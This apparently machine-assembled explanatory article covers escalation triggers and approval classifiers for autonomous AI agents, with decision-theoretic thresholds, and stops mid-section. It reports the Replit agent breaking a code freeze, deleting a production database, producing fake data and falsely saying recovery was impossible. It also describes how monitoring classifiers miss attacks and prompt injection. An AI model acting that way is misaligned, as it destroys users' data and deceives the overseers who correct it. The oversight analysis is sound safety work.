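# Escalation triggers that decide when an AI agent must consult a human

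## What an escalation trigger is

An escalation trigger is a condition under which an autonomous AI agent must pause and ask a human to decide. Here, an AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and spending money. Most of these actions need no human attention, but a few are dangerous, meaning that the person responsible would have stopped them if fully informed. A trigger is meant to bring the dangerous actions to a person before they happen, without interrupting that person for the rest. Each pause that a human answers is called a *consultation*, and that human is the *reviewer*.

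### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people building software businesses, was making an app with Replit, an online service whose agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's live production database, which by SaaStr's own account held 1,206 records of executives and over 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes. Heise's *Artificial intelligence* also describes a file of standing instructions that required the agent to show each proposed change and get explicit permission before making it. The agent ran a database command, `npm run db:push`, without doing either.

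Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable in a post quoted by Fortune (2025). The cause is much less certain. The press reported that the agent "panicked" when queries returned empty results, but that explanation comes from text the agent generated when Lemkin questioned it. The same agent generated the claim that nobody could restore the data, which Lemkin disproved by restoring it.

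The agent already had a rule that should have stopped the command. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* gives the wording as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". This has the form of an escalation trigger, because the condition is any change and the response is to ask. But the rule existed only as text in the agent's instructions, and nothing outside the agent checked the command against it before the command ran. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, and a twelfth would have been no more binding. When Lemkin tried another freeze on 20 July, the agent broke it within seconds of his posting that such freezes could not be enforced, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025).

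Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes what an agent is able to do from what it has authority to do, with deleting a database as one example. He proposes enforcing the important limits outside the component that generates the plans, in a mechanism small enough for people to verify. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, similarly distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action remains possible, from an effective gate, where the rejection changes what can happen next. Lemkin's freeze was advisory because it left the prohibited actions possible.

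Enforcement alone would not have made the rule workable, because "any change", taken literally, requires a consultation for every edit. Heise reports that Replit was using one database for preview, testing and production, so limiting the rule to "any command that alters the production database" would still have triggered consultations during routine development work. Limiting it to "any irreversible command" would have missed the deletion, which turned out to be reversible. A workable trigger needed a way to distinguish live data from test data, but Replit kept both in the same database.

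### Where a trigger sits

An agent runs in a loop. It observes something (a file, an error message, a reply), chooses an action, acts, and observes the result. An escalation trigger belongs after the agent chooses an action and before it acts.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, identifies seven points in an agent's loop where a system can place a check: when the agent forms a plan, retrieves context, selects a tool, fills in the tool's arguments, commits the action, and receives the output, and when the system seals the record of what happened. The commit is the last point where a check can block an action rather than undo it. Most existing systems put their checks there because that is where the call leaves the agent's software, but Tallam objects that a check at that point has little information about what the agent was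 trying to achieve. A check on the plan has the broadest context, but most current agent software has no explicit place for one. In the Replit case, a check at tool selection might have shown only that the agent was about to run a shell command. The command itself and the database it would reach become visible once the agent fills in the arguments.

A trigger differs from an outright ban, which involves no reviewer and is better for actions that nobody would ever approve. Replit eventually adopted a ban. According to its documentation, the agent's sessions now connect to a development database, so changes made there do not directly touch live data. Triggers are for actions that are sometimes right, such as changing a live database, which Lemkin would presumably have wanted to do at some later point. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) treats permissions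 and separated environments as the first line of defence, and leaves the decisions they do not settle to human supervision.

An after-the-fact audit lets the agent act and has a person inspect the result. This works well for a draft document but badly for an email, which can't be recalled once it is sent.

The last concept related to an escalation trigger is an interruption started by the human, which depends on that person watching and judging when to step in. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, distinguishes these interruptions from escalations started by the algorithm. It reports that workers who stepped into a chat before the algorithm escalated it could resolve the customer's problem and partly repair the customer's mood, but that human help was much less effective once the customer's frustration had built up. The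 workers chose which chats to enter, which may explain part of the difference, but the result suggests that a trigger can fire on the right case and still fire too late.

### The five parts of a trigger

A complete trigger specifies the quantity it monitors, the threshold or rule at which it fires, what the agent does while it waits, who answers, and what resets it. Written policies tend to cover the quantity and the rule and stop there. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical specimen:

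$$\text{escalate} \iff p_{\text{success}} < \tau_{\text{conf}} \;\lor\; \text{action} \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{irreversible}} \;\lor\; \text{cost} > B_{\text{auto}}$$

Under this formula, the agent consults a human if the estimated probability of success is below a confidence threshold, the action is on a list of irreversible actions, or the cost exceeds what the agent may spend alone. Because the clauses are joined by "or", adding one can increase the number of consultations but never reduce it. The formula doesn't specify what happens after the trigger fires.

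While the agent waits, the main hazard is a timeout that counts as consent. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) sets out a stricter scheme. Each held action carries a condition that would wake it, a deadline, and an outcome for when the deadline passes: refuse it, escalate it, or leave it unresolved. None of these outcomes lets the action run. When an answer arrives, the system repeats all its checks against the current state of the world before proceeding. If an agent proposes a change to a customer table at noon and an engineer approves it at five, other people may have written to the table in between, or someone may have withdrawn the agent's permission. Designers must also decide whether the agent stops entirely while it waits, which wastes time, or gets on with other work, some of which may then depend on an approval that never comes.

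It matters who answers a request, because reviewers are not interchangeable. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) describes a system that looks up the right person by role at the time of the request, such as a manager for a payment or a compliance officer for a regulatory question. It sends that person the state of the task, the proposed action, the agent's confidence and the applicable constraints. The reviewer can approve, reject or defer. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, specifies response times as well as the responsible parties. The content of the request matters as much as who receives it. Someone building an app without a developer might well have approved a prompt that showed only `npm run db:push`.

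The reset determines when the trigger can fire again. An approval might cover one command, or it might cover all commands of that type until the session ends, in which case the trigger won't fire for the next dangerous one. For quantities that accumulate, the reset also changes what the limit means. If the running total for a $100 spending limit returns to zero at each approval, the agent can spend another $100 before it must consult again. If the total never resets, the agent must consult on every purchase after the first $100.

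### What a trigger can monitor

The simplest trigger monitors the class of action, such as deletions, payments, or anything sent outside the company. A class is easy to check and hard to dispute, but it treats deleting a scratch table the same as deleting the customer list. An estimate of the action's risk can distinguish the two, if a person or system can produce one. A trigger can also monitor the agent's own uncertainty. This may draw on information that no outside check has, but it won't catch a confident mistake.

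Other quantities can be measured only over many actions. One is drift, meaning how far the work has moved from what the human last asked for or saw. An agent that started by repairing a sign-up form and is reorganising the user table forty edits later may never have taken a step that looked alarming. Another is a trend over many actions. In *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), the software that coordinates the agents requests a review when unusual behaviour or accumulating cost calls for one. Recent errors are also worth monitoring. The day before Lemkin reported the deletion, he was complaining of fake data and false reports about tests. In hindsight, a trigger tied to such incidents might have returned control to him in time. Yan and colleagues offer some evidence that past errors help predict later ones. On two collections of agent records, statistical models that included earlier incidents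 predicted later ones better than matched models without them. They call the analysis exploratory, and the error labels for one of the collections are provisional.

Finally, a trigger can fire on a schedule, such as every hour or every hundredth action, whatever the agent is doing. This requires no theory of which actions are dangerous, but it has a drawback, which the arithmetic below shows.

### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

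Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and 2 of them are dangerous. The *base rate*, the share of all actions that are dangerous before any trigger applies, is then 0.2%. Suppose also that a trigger catches 90% of the dangerous actions and flags 1% of the harmless ones. (All these numbers are invented.)

A *miss* is a dangerous action that goes ahead without a consultation, and a *false alarm* is a consultation about a harmless action. On an average day the trigger catches 1.8 dangerous actions and misses 0.2, or one every five days. It also flags 1% of the 998 harmless actions, which makes about 10 false alarms. The reviewer therefore gets about 12 requests a day, of which about 15% are about dangerous actions.

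People often find the 15% surprising, since a trigger with a 90% catch rate and a 1% error rate sounds as if it should be right nearly every time it fires. The reason it isn't is that harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by 499 to 1, so that a small fraction of the harmless ones is still a larger number than nearly all of the dangerous ones. With $b$ for the base rate, $h$ for the share of dangerous actions caught and $f$ for the share of harmless actions flagged, the share of consultations that concern real danger is

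$$\frac{b\,h}{b\,h + (1-b)\,f} = \frac{0.002 \times 0.9}{0.002 \times 0.9 + 0.998 \times 0.01} \approx 0.15$$

Raising the catch rate to 100% increases the share of consultations that involve a harmful action only from 15% to 17%. Cutting the flagged share of harmless actions from 1% to 0.1% instead increases it to 64%. The phrase "false-alarm rate" is ambiguous because, for the same trigger, it can mean either the 1% of harmless actions that are flagged or the 85% of consultations that turn out to involve no harmful action.

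The base rate also differs between a test and a deployment. In one of the collections that Yan and colleagues analysed, from a benchmark that sets agents' objectives against their constraints, 270 of 9,017 decisions (about 3%) were failures. Not all of those failures are dangerous in the sense used here, but at a base rate of 3% the invented trigger would be right in about 74% of its consultations. Anyone who tested it there would overestimate how often it is right at a base rate of 0.2%.

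Here is the same invented day under four policies:

| Policy | Consultations | Dangerous actions caught | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consult on every action | 1,000 | 2 | 998 | 0 |
| The trigger above | about 12 | 1.8 | about 10 | 0.2 |
| Consult on every hundredth action | 10 | 0.02 | about 10 | 1.98 |
| Never consult | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Consulting a human at fixed intervals takes almost as much of the reviewer's time as using the trigger but catches one-ninetieth as many dangerous actions, at least if each consultation covers only the action at hand.

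Consulting on everything gives zero misses in the last column, but at thirty seconds a request it takes a reviewer eight hours and twenty minutes a day. The agent can also go no faster than the reviewer reads, which removes most of the reason for having an agent. The zero counts only the trigger's misses, so it leaves out dangerous actions that a reviewer approves without checking carefully, which do the same damage. A reviewer who has found 400 harmless requests in a row has good reason to skim the next, a decline in attention usually called *approval fatigue*. Never consulting takes none of the reviewer's time and lets through 2 dangerous actions a day, or 730 a year.

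The hypothetical trigger still misses about 73 harmful actions a year. Lowering its threshold would catch some of them but also flag more harmless actions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss does compared with the burden of a consultation, and the two error rates don't measure either.

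## When a single consultation is worth its cost

Take a single action that an agent is about to perform. Let $p$ be the probability that the action is dangerous, $L$ the loss if a dangerous action goes ahead, $r$ the chance that the reviewer catches it, and $c$ the cost of asking, which covers both the reviewer's time and the delay. If the agent goes ahead without asking, the expected loss is $pL$. If it asks, the cost $c$ is certain, and a dangerous action still gets past the reviewer with probability $1-r$, so the expected total is $c + p(1-r)L$. Asking is cheaper when

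$$c + p(1-r)L < pL, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p \times L \times r > c$$

The consultation prevents an average loss of $p \times L \times r$. The agent should ask when this loss is greater than $c$, that is, when $p$ is above $c/(Lr)$.

Suppose that asking costs $2, which might be thirty seconds of an engineer's time at $120 an hour plus a dollar's worth of delay. Suppose also that a dangerous action would cost $10,000 and the reviewer catches 90% of dangerous actions. The agent should then ask whenever the chance of danger is above 2 in 9,000, or 1 in 4,500. Even when an action is 99.9% likely to be harmless, asking is well worth the $2 because it prevents an expected loss of $9. If the agent has to wait for the engineer to return from lunch, and the whole consultation costs $50, the threshold rises to 1 in 180.

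### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow published a version of this rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that could decline to classify an input instead of guessing. His version assumes a perfect reviewer ($r = 1$), so the threshold on danger is $c/L$ and the system should act only if its probability of being right exceeds $1 - c/L$. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive the same threshold for agents built on language models and prove that, if the agent's probability estimates are accurate, no other threshold minimises the expected cost.

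If asking a question costs $2 and a wrong action could lose $10,000, Chow's rule requires the agent to be 99.98% sure before it acts alone. An agent that is 99% sure has fifty times the acceptable chance of being wrong. If the possible loss is only $50, 96% is enough. Many written policies set a fixed confidence threshold, which can't be right for both actions. *Removable Defects* (2026) calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant", and concludes that a system is badly built if nobody can adjust its threshold as the stakes change.

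### What a weak reviewer changes

Real reviewers can catch far less than the 90% assumed in the example. In a controlled study reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, the example's threshold for asking rises from 1 in 4,500 to 1 in 680, so the agent should ask less often.

An action can still be dangerous when asking about it isn't worth the cost. Suppose an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the $10,000 loss. Going ahead without asking has an expected cost of $10. Asking the good reviewer lowers that to $3, made up of $2 for the question and $1 for the dangers the reviewer misses. Asking the weak reviewer raises it to $10.64, so the agent is right not to ask that reviewer, but another safeguard could still reduce the $10. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands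 in the study, and a check that good would cut the expected loss to $1.10, plus the cost of running it. A backup that turned the $10,000 loss into a $200 restore would cut it to 20 cents.

### Answers that would change nothing

The rule is an instance of a more general idea, the *value of information*, which Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, trace to work by Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961 and Howard in 1966. Let $V(b)$ be the expected value of the best choice available given beliefs $b$, and let $b_y$ be the beliefs after hearing answer $y$. The value of asking is then

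$$\text{VoI} = \sum_y P(y)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

and the question is worth asking if this exceeds its cost. If the same choice would be best after every possible answer, the value is zero, however interesting the answers are.

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a candy factory, where a planning agent doesn't know that the prices of two ingredients have changed. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the best achievable profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so asking about it wouldn't help the planner. The true price of maltose does change the best blend, so it is worth asking about. The paper tested four language models, and they were not good at telling such facts apart. They uncovered 39–52% of the facts that changed the best plan and 32–41% of similar-sounding facts that didn't.

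When an escalation trigger sends an action to a human, the human can answer "go ahead" or "stop". The answer is worth $pLr$ if the agent would otherwise have gone ahead. But the agent could also drop the action without asking. If a harmless action brings a benefit $B$ and dropping it brings nothing, even a perfect reviewer is worth only the smaller of $pL$ and $(1-p)B$.

Suppose an agent wants to delete old log files to save $1 of storage, but there is a one in ten chance that someone needs them, in which case deleting them would cost $500. The agent should keep the files without asking, even though the expected loss from deleting them is $50 and a question costs only $2. Asking would gain at most 90 cents on average, because there is a nine in ten chance that the files can be safely deleted, saving $1.

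Even when the stakes are high, consulting a human can also be pointless if the reviewer misses most dangers. Suppose a change worth $200 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 million loss. The expected loss of $1,000 exceeds the change's value, so the agent shouldn't go ahead alone. A reviewer who catches 90% of dangers reduces the expected loss to $100, which makes the change worth proposing. A reviewer who catches 13.6% reduces it only to $864, so the agent shouldn't make the change even if the reviewer approves it.

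Dong and colleagues tested the general rule on agents that asked yes/no questions to identify an animal, worth 1 point, or a patient's disease, worth 10. They compared it with alternatives that included confidence thresholds tuned separately for each question cost. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a cost of 0.05 points per question, the rule scored 5.01 and the best alternative 3.65. At 0.10, the rule scored 1.38 and the best alternative 2.28. At 0.20, the rule scored −0.96, worse than never asking. With accurate probabilities this shouldn't happen on average, since the agent asks only when it expects a net gain. The most likely explanation is that the model overestimated how much its questions would help.

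### Actions that cannot be undone

The loss from an action, $L$, is the damage that remains after the best available repair, plus the cost of the repair. An irreversible action therefore has a higher $L$ and a lower threshold for asking. If a backup limits the loss to $200 instead of $10,000, the agent should ask when the chance of that loss exceeds 1 in 90, instead of 1 in 4,500. Anthropic uses a similar idea in a ten-point scale for grading harm in its users' sessions. A fully reversible action in the user's own workspace scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code, which nobody can take back, scores 10.

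Irreversibility also makes waiting valuable. Say an agent could delete an old backup today and save $600 on storage, but there is a 5% chance that the new backup is unreadable, in which case the deletion would cost $10,000. The expected gain from deleting today is $600 minus $500, or $100, so a simple cost-benefit calculation favours deletion. However, a test tonight will show whether the new backup works. If the agent waits, at a cost of $10 for another day's storage, it can delete the old backup in the 95% of cases where that is safe and keep it in the rest, for an expected gain of $560. If the agent could restore deleted files for free, it would have no reason to wait, because it could delete the old backup today and restore it if the test failed.

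Arrow and Fisher published this argument in 1974, about whether to develop a piece of land or preserve it. As Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets it out, someone who decides after learning the facts gets the average of the best outcomes, while someone who decides beforehand gets only the best of the average outcomes:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\text{act},\ \text{refrain})\big] \;\ge\; \max\big(\mathbb{E}[\text{act}],\ \mathbb{E}[\text{refrain}]\big)$$

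The difference between the two sides is the value of keeping the option open, which exists only if someone learns something in the meantime. If the backup test weren't going to run, waiting would waste $10. The wait is also wasted when a request sits in a queue for five hours and the person who approves it knows no more than the agent did at noon.

Waiting can itself do irreversible harm. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of climate policy, where delaying an expensive commitment also allows more warming. An agent that pauses to ask before cutting off an intruder's access has the same problem, so $c$ should include the damage done during the pause.

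An agent can also learn more without consulting a person. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) analyzes a small language model that can hand its work to a stronger one. The paper shows that comparing "hand over now" with "finish alone" leaves out a third option, which is to take one more step and see whether it settles the matter. For a coding agent, that step might be a read-only query showing which database a command would reach. The agent should try this before interrupting anyone, because it takes almost no effort.

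### How accurate the estimates must be

Nobody knows $p$, so it has to be estimated. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that systematic bias in the estimate raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. They also find that most of the language models they tested overestimate their own accuracy. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors.

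The agent needs to know only which side of the threshold an action falls on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a system that acts when its confidence is above 80%, so it doesn't matter whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. This works well for thresholds like 80% but badly for 1 in 4,500, where an error of one percentage point is enough to put a safe action on the wrong side.

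Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) ran into this difficulty in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, with a model that predicts when the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. They treated a missed warm day as equivalent to 100 expert reviews, so a day predicted to be safe needed review if the chance of error was above 1%. They then trained a second model, on 1,195 examples, to estimate when the first was wrong. It ranked the errors better than the first model's own confidence did, but using it led to a higher total loss, equivalent to 0.567 reviews a day instead of 0.416. Most of the difference came from sending 44% of days for review instead of 31%.

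Some errors in $p$ cost much more than others, though. With the $10,000 loss and the 90% reviewer, an agent that mistakes a 1 in 3,000 danger for 1 in 6,000 saves $2 by not asking but gives up $3 of protection, so it is $1 worse off. An agent that mistakes a 1 in 10 danger for 1 in 10,000 is $898 worse off. Avoiding being confidently wrong matters most, as Shaikh also concludes from his own model.

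An agent that decides alone whether a consultation is worth its cost would stop asking once it was sure of its own judgment, even if that judgment was poor. This is a reason not to leave the calculation entirely to the agent. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a similar choice, in which a robot can either act or let a human switch it off. It finds that the robot has an incentive to allow the switch if it is uncertain what the human wants and the human is reasonably rational. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) adds that this incentive weakens when the robot is confident and knows the human is irrational.

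People also disagree about which actions are dangerous. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model label 125 coding-agent actions while playing three different reviewers. The "pragmatic" reviewer labeled 87 actions safe, while the "cautious" one labeled 45 safe. Defining a dangerous action as one the responsible person would have stopped settles whose opinion counts, but somebody still has to predict that opinion.

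The loss may be even harder to estimate than the probability, but a rough estimate is often enough. For an action with a 1 in 1,000 chance of danger, the 90% reviewer is worth consulting if the loss would exceed $2,222. An engineer can often say that losing the production database would cost more than that without knowing whether the figure is $50,000 or $5 million. If the loss is unlimited, any chance of danger justifies a consultation, so someone has to choose a finite ceiling to get a usable threshold, such as the value of the business plus the damage it could do to others.

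An agent could also try to decide without estimating $p$. Tang and colleagues measure the value of a fact by *minimax regret*, which means choosing the option whose worst case falls least short of the best choice in hindsight. Going ahead with a dangerous action has a regret of $Lr - c$, and asking about a harmless one has a regret of $c$, so the agent should ask whenever $Lr$ exceeds $2c$, which is the ordinary rule with $p$ set to one half. If a question costs $2 and the reviewer is 90% reliable, the agent would ask about any action that could lose more than $4.44.

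Yu and colleagues' system is designed to send cases unlike its training data for human review as a fallback. When they moved it to ten other river stations, it sent every day for review. That was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten, but only with a reviewer who never made mistakes or ran out of time.

### When asking does harm

The derivation assumed that asking about a harmless action costs $c$ and nothing more. But reviewers also reject good actions. If they reject a share $s$ of the harmless ones, and each such mistake costs $K$, the agent should ask when

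$$p\,L\,r > c + (1-p)\,s\,K$$

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reject 3% of its permission prompts, so the share of harmless actions they wrongly reject can't be much higher than that. If each wrong rejection costs $50 in rework, the threshold for consulting a human rises modestly, from 1 in 4,500 to about 1 in 2,600.

The change is very large if a wrong rejection costs as much as a wrong approval. If each mistake costs $10,000 and a reviewer is wrong 10% of the time in both directions, consulting them is worthwhile only when the chance of danger is above about 1 in 10. Shaikh's threshold has the same form. In his system, a stronger model takes over the task and is right with probability $q$. The smaller model should hand over when its own chance of success is below $q - c/L$, where $c$ is the cost of handing over and $L$ is the cost of a mistake. Chow's rule is the case $q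 = 1$.

Yu and colleagues penalize a wrong review as heavily as a wrong automatic decision. They calculate that review improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the cases sent for review, a threshold of 93% in their data. In simulation, a reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered the system's overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%.

Most agent actions are closer to the $50 case. If a human wrongly stops an agent from deleting a table, the agent can explain its reasons and ask again. An urgent security patch is an exception, since rejecting it may do as much damage as approving a bad one.

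A harder objection to the simple rule is that $c$ and $r$ depend on how many requests the reviewer has already had. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. When the agent asked about every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it asked about 64% of actions. This result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and isn't evidence about real people, but it shows how asking more often could make review less effective.

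The remedy is to include in each request's cost the harm it does to later ones. Suppose that a reviewer on Turan's curve has passed the 25th request and will see ten more today, each with a 15% chance of a $10,000 loss. One extra request lowers reliability on all ten by two percentage points, which adds $300 to the expected loss and raises the cost of the request from $2 to $302. At a 90% catch rate, the agent should then ask only if the chance of danger is above about 1 in 30. If the reviewer can take only a fixed number of requests, Yu and colleagues prove that the best policy is to send the cases with the largest expected saving. Their proof assumes that reviewing one case has no effect on the others, so it covers a limit on the reviewer's time but not fatigue within that limit.

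### When to ask about a whole class of actions

The agent in the earlier example takes 1,000 actions a day, 2 of them dangerous. If nothing distinguishes the dangerous ones, each action has a 1 in 500 chance of being dangerous. This is above the threshold of 1 in 4,500, so the agent should ask about all of them, spending $2,000 a day to prevent $18,000 in losses. (This assumes the reviewer still catches 90% of dangerous actions when handling 1,000 requests, which no reviewer would.) With the earlier trigger, which caught 90% of the dangerous actions and flagged 1% of the harmless ones, about 988 actions go unflagged. Each of these has about a 1 in 4,900 chance of being dangerous, just below the threshold, so the agent can take them without asking. If the trigger caught only 85%, the chance would be about 1 in 3,300, and the agent should go back to asking about everything.

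An agent should therefore always ask before taking any action in a class when no available evidence could bring the estimated risk of any action in it below the threshold. This happens easily when losses are large. If a bad change to a production database would cost $500,000, the threshold is 1 in 225,000. To show with 95% confidence that such changes are safer than that, a company would need a record of about 675,000 of them without an accident. Since it won't have one, it can skip the estimate and require a consultation every time. Anthropic similarly advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even with its classifier running. The classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets outside the company.

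An action doesn't belong in the "always ask" class just because it is irreversible. For example, an agent can't unsend a reply to a meeting invitation. But suppose a consultation costs $2 and the reviewer catches 90% of errors. If the worst outcome would cost less than $2.22, asking isn't worth it even when the reply is certain to be wrong, because the review would save less than $2 on average.

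## Triggers that judge one action at a time

The simplest trigger is a list of types of action that always need approval. OpenAI (2026) uses such lists with Codex, its coding agent. Each rule matches the first words of a command and allows the command, blocks it or requires approval. For example, one rule lets the agent view and list proposed code changes without asking. Similar lists cover network access. The agent can contact OpenAI's own domains freely but can never contact pastebin.com, a public site for sharing text. It must ask before contacting a domain on neither list.

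The default for unlisted cases matters a lot because nobody can foresee every domain or command. A list of only dangerous actions lets the agent go ahead with any that the writer forgot, whereas a list of only safe actions makes it consult a human about anything unlisted, which wastes some time but can't delete anything.

Lists also suit decisions that belong to a particular person, however capable the agent is. Sato (2026), in *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems*, gives the example of an agent that manages appointments under a treatment plan and concludes that advancing a chemotherapy cycle would make the treatment more effective. The agent has permission to change the schedule, but the policy requires an oncologist to approve this change, whatever the agent's assessment. (The document is one person's proposal for an internet standard and has no official standing.)

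Lists work badly when the words of a command don't reveal its effect. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) gives the example of `python script.py`, which may be safe or unsafe depending on what the file contains. Requiring approval every time interrupts the user constantly, but never requiring it permits almost anything, since a Python script can run other commands. Many users choose not to be asked. Anthropic found in June 2026 that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval, and that rules allowing all Python commands were common. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit in a "sizable minority" of Codex users at OpenAI.

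### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act doesn't contain a list of escalation triggers that a company could copy. The current text of *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, override its decisions and stop it. The oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use".

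The article sets no probability, loss or number of actions at which a system must consult someone. Its only "always ask" rule covers remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. For everything else, a person who watches the system and has a stop button might be enough, without any trigger.

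None of this applies yet. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the dates it adopted in June 2026 are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Even then, many agents will fall outside the article. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk, which depends on whether they are used in areas such as the administration of justice or access to education. An agent that edits a company's sign-up form probably isn't high-risk.

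### A sandbox whose edge is the trigger

A sandbox limits which files a program can change and which network addresses it can reach. The operating system enforces the limits, so the wording of a command doesn't matter. If `python script.py` tries to send a file to an outside server, the attempt fails, even if nobody has read the script. These limits can serve as the trigger, with the agent working freely within them and asking a human when it needs to go beyond them.

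In its default mode, Codex can read files, edit files in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it can't use the network. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval. At that rate, the agent in the running example, which takes 1,000 actions a day, would send its reviewer 72 requests a day. Reviewing them at thirty seconds each would take 36 minutes, compared with more than eight hours to review all 1,000 actions.

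Most of those 36 minutes would go on harmless requests, such as fetching a web page, because the boundary depends on what an action can reach, not on whether it does harm. If users get too many requests, OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises changing the boundary, for instance by adding a scratch folder where the agent may write. It warns against broad exceptions such as "any Python command", which can remove the boundary.

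A sandbox wouldn't have protected Lemkin's production database, because the agent needed the same database for its development work.

### Claude Code's auto mode

In Claude Code's auto mode, released in March 2026, a second language model, called the *classifier*, answers requests at the boundary. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system with three tiers.

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run immediately. So do commands that match the user's own narrow rules. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as permission for all Python commands, because they would let the most damaging commands skip review.
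2. Changes to files inside the project folder also run immediately, on the grounds that the developer can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

A system with these tiers can still have an "always ask" list. According to Anthropic, before Claude Code calls the classifier, it checks any rules that forbid an action or explicitly require it to ask the user.

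The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the filter doesn't flag an action, the action runs. Otherwise, the second stage takes the same input and reasons step by step before deciding. Reasoning takes more time and computation, so the classifier uses it only on the few actions that the filter flags. The two prompts differ only in their last instruction, so the second stage can reuse most of the first stage's computation.

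The classifier has more than twenty default rules for what to block, such as destroying data irreversibly, weakening security or skipping the review of shared code. It must also decide whether the user authorised the action, and it must treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", for example, the classifier should block the deletion of branches on the shared server, because the user may have meant only the local copies.

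Agents can also delegate work to other agents, which makes authorisation harder to judge. The second agent receives its task where a user's message would normally be, so the first agent's instructions look like the user's. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while the user's real messages are still available for comparison.

### Why the classifier doesn't read the agent's prose

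The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's own prose. If it read that prose, it might accept an agent's claim that a deletion is safe because the user approved it earlier. The classifier also doesn't receive the results of commands, because a web page or file can contain instructions planted by an attacker (*prompt injection*). A separate check scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attack.

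Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. It did worse on a set of dangerous actions when it also received the agent's prose and the command results. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when it received only the commands, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

A classifier that isn't shown the agent's own account can still be given facts about the agent's surroundings. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, Anthropic gave the classifier more of this information, such as whether a code repository is public. An otherwise routine push can be a leak if the repository is public. Anthropic reports that the share of Apollo's attacks that got past the classifier fell from 12% to 7%, mainly because of this added context.

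### What the second stage gains and loses

According to the March 2026 figures, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%, but more dangerous actions got through. Of 52 dangerous actions that agents had really attempted, the first stage alone missed 6.6% and the two together missed 17%, though the 17% is imprecise because there were so few cases. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, adding the second stage raised misses from 1.8% to 5.7%. The second stage handles only actions that the first has flagged, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch anything the first stage missed.

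In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but read the user's consent too broadly. For example, it took "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite the code's shared history. In other cases it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. This is a good reason to ask the user in such cases, since the user knows what they meant by "clean up".

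To apply the figures to the running example, suppose that all 1,000 actions go through the classifier and that every flag goes to a person:

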